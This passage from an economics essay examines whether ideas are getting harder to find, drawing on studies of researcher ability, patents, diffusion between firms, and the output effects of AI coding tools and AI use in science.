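These calculations assume that ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress. Bloom and colleagues also considered a case in which researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that output rises with effort to the power of 0.75. Ten times as many researchers would then make only 5.6 times as much progress. The reduction might be larger for copies of a single AI model, which tend to have similar ideas.

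### Less able researchers

Research might also have become less productive because the average researcher has become less able. The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used data on earnings in different sectors to estimate how far average ability fell as research drew in less able people. If it fell by 37% to 53%, the range Smith cites, an average researcher from before the expansion would be worth between 1.6 and 2.1 of today's.

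Ekerdt and Wu conclude that a substantial part of the decline in research productivity is temporary, since the share of people who do research can't keep rising forever. Bloom and colleagues, however, say their measure already allows for falling average ability among researchers. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to research spending and therefore less to measured effort. Ekerdt and Wu's effect could explain some of the decline that Bloom measured only if pay follows ability loosely, as it might under fixed salary scales.

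Even if lower ability explained half of the decline, *β* would fall only from 3.1 to about 1.6, which is still too high for innovation to accelerate through this channel alone. But the finding is a reason to add machine researchers rather than recruit more people. Each copy of an AI system as good as the average researcher from before the expansion would contribute at least 1.6 times as much as today's average researcher, and its advantage over the next person a laboratory could hire would be even larger.

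### Counting ideas with patents

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth instead of counting them directly, by defining an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An essay in Asterisk points out that if plant breeders developed better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and this method would make the breeders look unproductive. The crop figures in the table are open to this objection because they record yields on working farms.

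Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, avoid this problem by using patents to measure ideas. They built a 45-year record of patenting by every US firm and examined the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. The average number of patents per unit of research has risen, and they found no systematic sign that the same research yields fewer patents than it used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster also raise their output per worker faster. This relationship has stayed fairly steady, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

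One objection is that patents are a poor measure of ideas. Companies can get more of them by splitting one invention into several applications. Many patents protect nothing of value, while the small improvements that Hanson considers most important usually go unpatented. Fort and colleagues therefore also looked at breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and frozen foods both qualify. According to Asterisk, which describes a 2025 version of the study, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. This is better evidence than a simple count, though a patent might also qualify just because it used a fashionable term early.

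A less reassuring result in the 2025 version is that the average patent is worth less than it used to be, judging by the stock market's reaction. Asterisk takes this to mean that firms are making better technologies but earning less from them. It could also mean that investors see less value in the ideas themselves.

*The Rising Returns to R&D*, which also uses US Census Bureau data but does not rely on patent counts, found that the returns to an extra dollar of research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also inferred that research now becomes obsolete faster, and found signs of growing technological rivalry. These findings could explain why firms gain from research while the economy gains less. A new product that mostly replaces one a competitor launched a year earlier can be very profitable without adding much to the country's output.

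### How both studies could be right

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a 10% increase in a firm's patents always goes with a 1% increase in its productivity. A firm with 100 patents would need 10 more to gain that 1%, and a firm with 1,000 would need 100 more. If each patent takes the same amount of research, the larger firm has to do ten times as much research for the same percentage gain. Patents per researcher and the link from patents to growth would both be constant, as Fort and colleagues roughly found. But research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, would fall by 90% as a firm grew from 100 patents to 1,000.

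This example does not explain the decline in growth unrelated to patents. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that factors other than firms' own inventions are responsible, but those factors could include ideas from elsewhere, because firms also grow by adopting inventions they did not make, such as electric motors and spreadsheets. If widely useful inventions had become rarer, most firms would grow more slowly whatever they patented, and the decline would still appear in growth unrelated to patents. The study therefore can't rule out a shortage of big ideas.

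It also gives little support to the claim that more ideas would add almost nothing to growth, because firms that patent more still tend to grow faster. Some of that growth may come at competitors' expense, and well-managed firms may be better at both patenting and growing. Still, if the relationship is at least partly causal, machine-generated inventions would raise growth. They would not remove whatever else slows firms down, so the total effect could be disappointing.

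### Slow diffusion between firms

One rival explanation is that good ideas no longer spread as readily from the best firms to the rest. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates built a model in which lagging firms sometimes catch up with the leader in their industry. When they compared possible causes of the economy's declining dynamism, slower catch-up explained almost all of the decline. The Economic Innovation Group describes this as slower diffusion of ideas and cites evidence that leading firms are pulling further ahead. Asterisk is more cautious, because the model includes the probability that a firm catches up but not the reason it does. A lagging firm might know what the leader does but be unable to raise the money to copy it.

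Growth also depends on which firms expand. Suppose a leading firm produces 150 units per worker, a lagging firm produces 100, and the leader employs 60% of the workers. The economy's average is 130. If new ideas raise both firms' productivity by 5% but the leader's share of workers drops to 50%, the average rises by only about 1%, to roughly 131.

A 2017 study by Ryan Decker and colleagues found something similar in the United States, according to Asterisk. Productivity within the average firm had grown as fast as before, but less productive firms had gained market share. This does not fit easily with the evidence that market leaders are both more productive and increasingly dominant, so economists have not yet agreed on what went wrong.

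Fatih Karahan and colleagues found that slower growth in the labour supply since the 1970s was an important reason for the decline in start-ups. Regulation may also play a part, although Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok concluded that federal rules alone can't explain the loss of dynamism. The Economic Innovation Group warns that such obstacles could keep even millions of machine geniuses from bringing a productivity boom.

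AI might remove one of these obstacles. A small manufacturer that did not know how the best factories schedule their work could ask an LLM and benefit from an idea that is decades old. If Hanson is right that societies are bad at getting ideas to the people who need them, AI's ability to spread existing ideas could matter more than its ability to produce new ones. Spreading ideas would help much less when a firm is held back by a lack of money or customers.

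### When writing code becomes cheap

Software provides some early evidence of what happens when AI makes one stage of production much cheaper. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

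| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers therefore made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. At that elasticity, an unlimited supply of an input that accounts for half of the work would raise output by only 26%. In the earlier example of creativity and testing, where the elasticity was 0.5, output could at most double.

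*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect on code itself. In a sample of about 160,000 developers, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but code contributions rose by only 3.6%. The results probably differ partly because this figure describes developers in general, while Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who adopted the tools, including the latest agents.

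Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen more modestly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of these applications attracted hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar result for books from Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that LLMs tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

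These results are some evidence against the abundance argument, although they confirm that bottlenecks exist. Writing code is mostly a way of carrying out an idea. If people had many good ideas for apps and lacked only programmers, cheaper programming should have led to a wave of popular new apps. Perhaps there was no backlog of good ideas, or perhaps users have not yet found the good apps among so many others. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where many worthwhile projects may have been waiting for a programmer.

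### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI also produce more, but the effect on science as a whole is harder to judge. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. The difference remained among scientists with similar early careers, although those who take up new methods may also be more ambitious or better funded.

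To compare the range of topics, the team turned papers into vectors, as in the comparisons of product ideas, and measured how widely samples of them were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with a 22% drop in scientists' engagement with each other's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards data-rich subjects, where it helps to automate established work instead of opening new fields.

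A contraction of under 5% is small, and science could still be covering more topics overall because AI users publish so much more. But even a small contraction matters if research within a field becomes less productive over time, as Bloom and colleagues found for most of their examples. A tool that kept scientists in well-studied fields would then bring them sooner to the point where progress is hardest. Most of the AI in these papers was conventional machine learning, which needs large amounts of data. LLMs might make it easier to study subjects with little data, but the first papers from the LLM era show much the same pattern.
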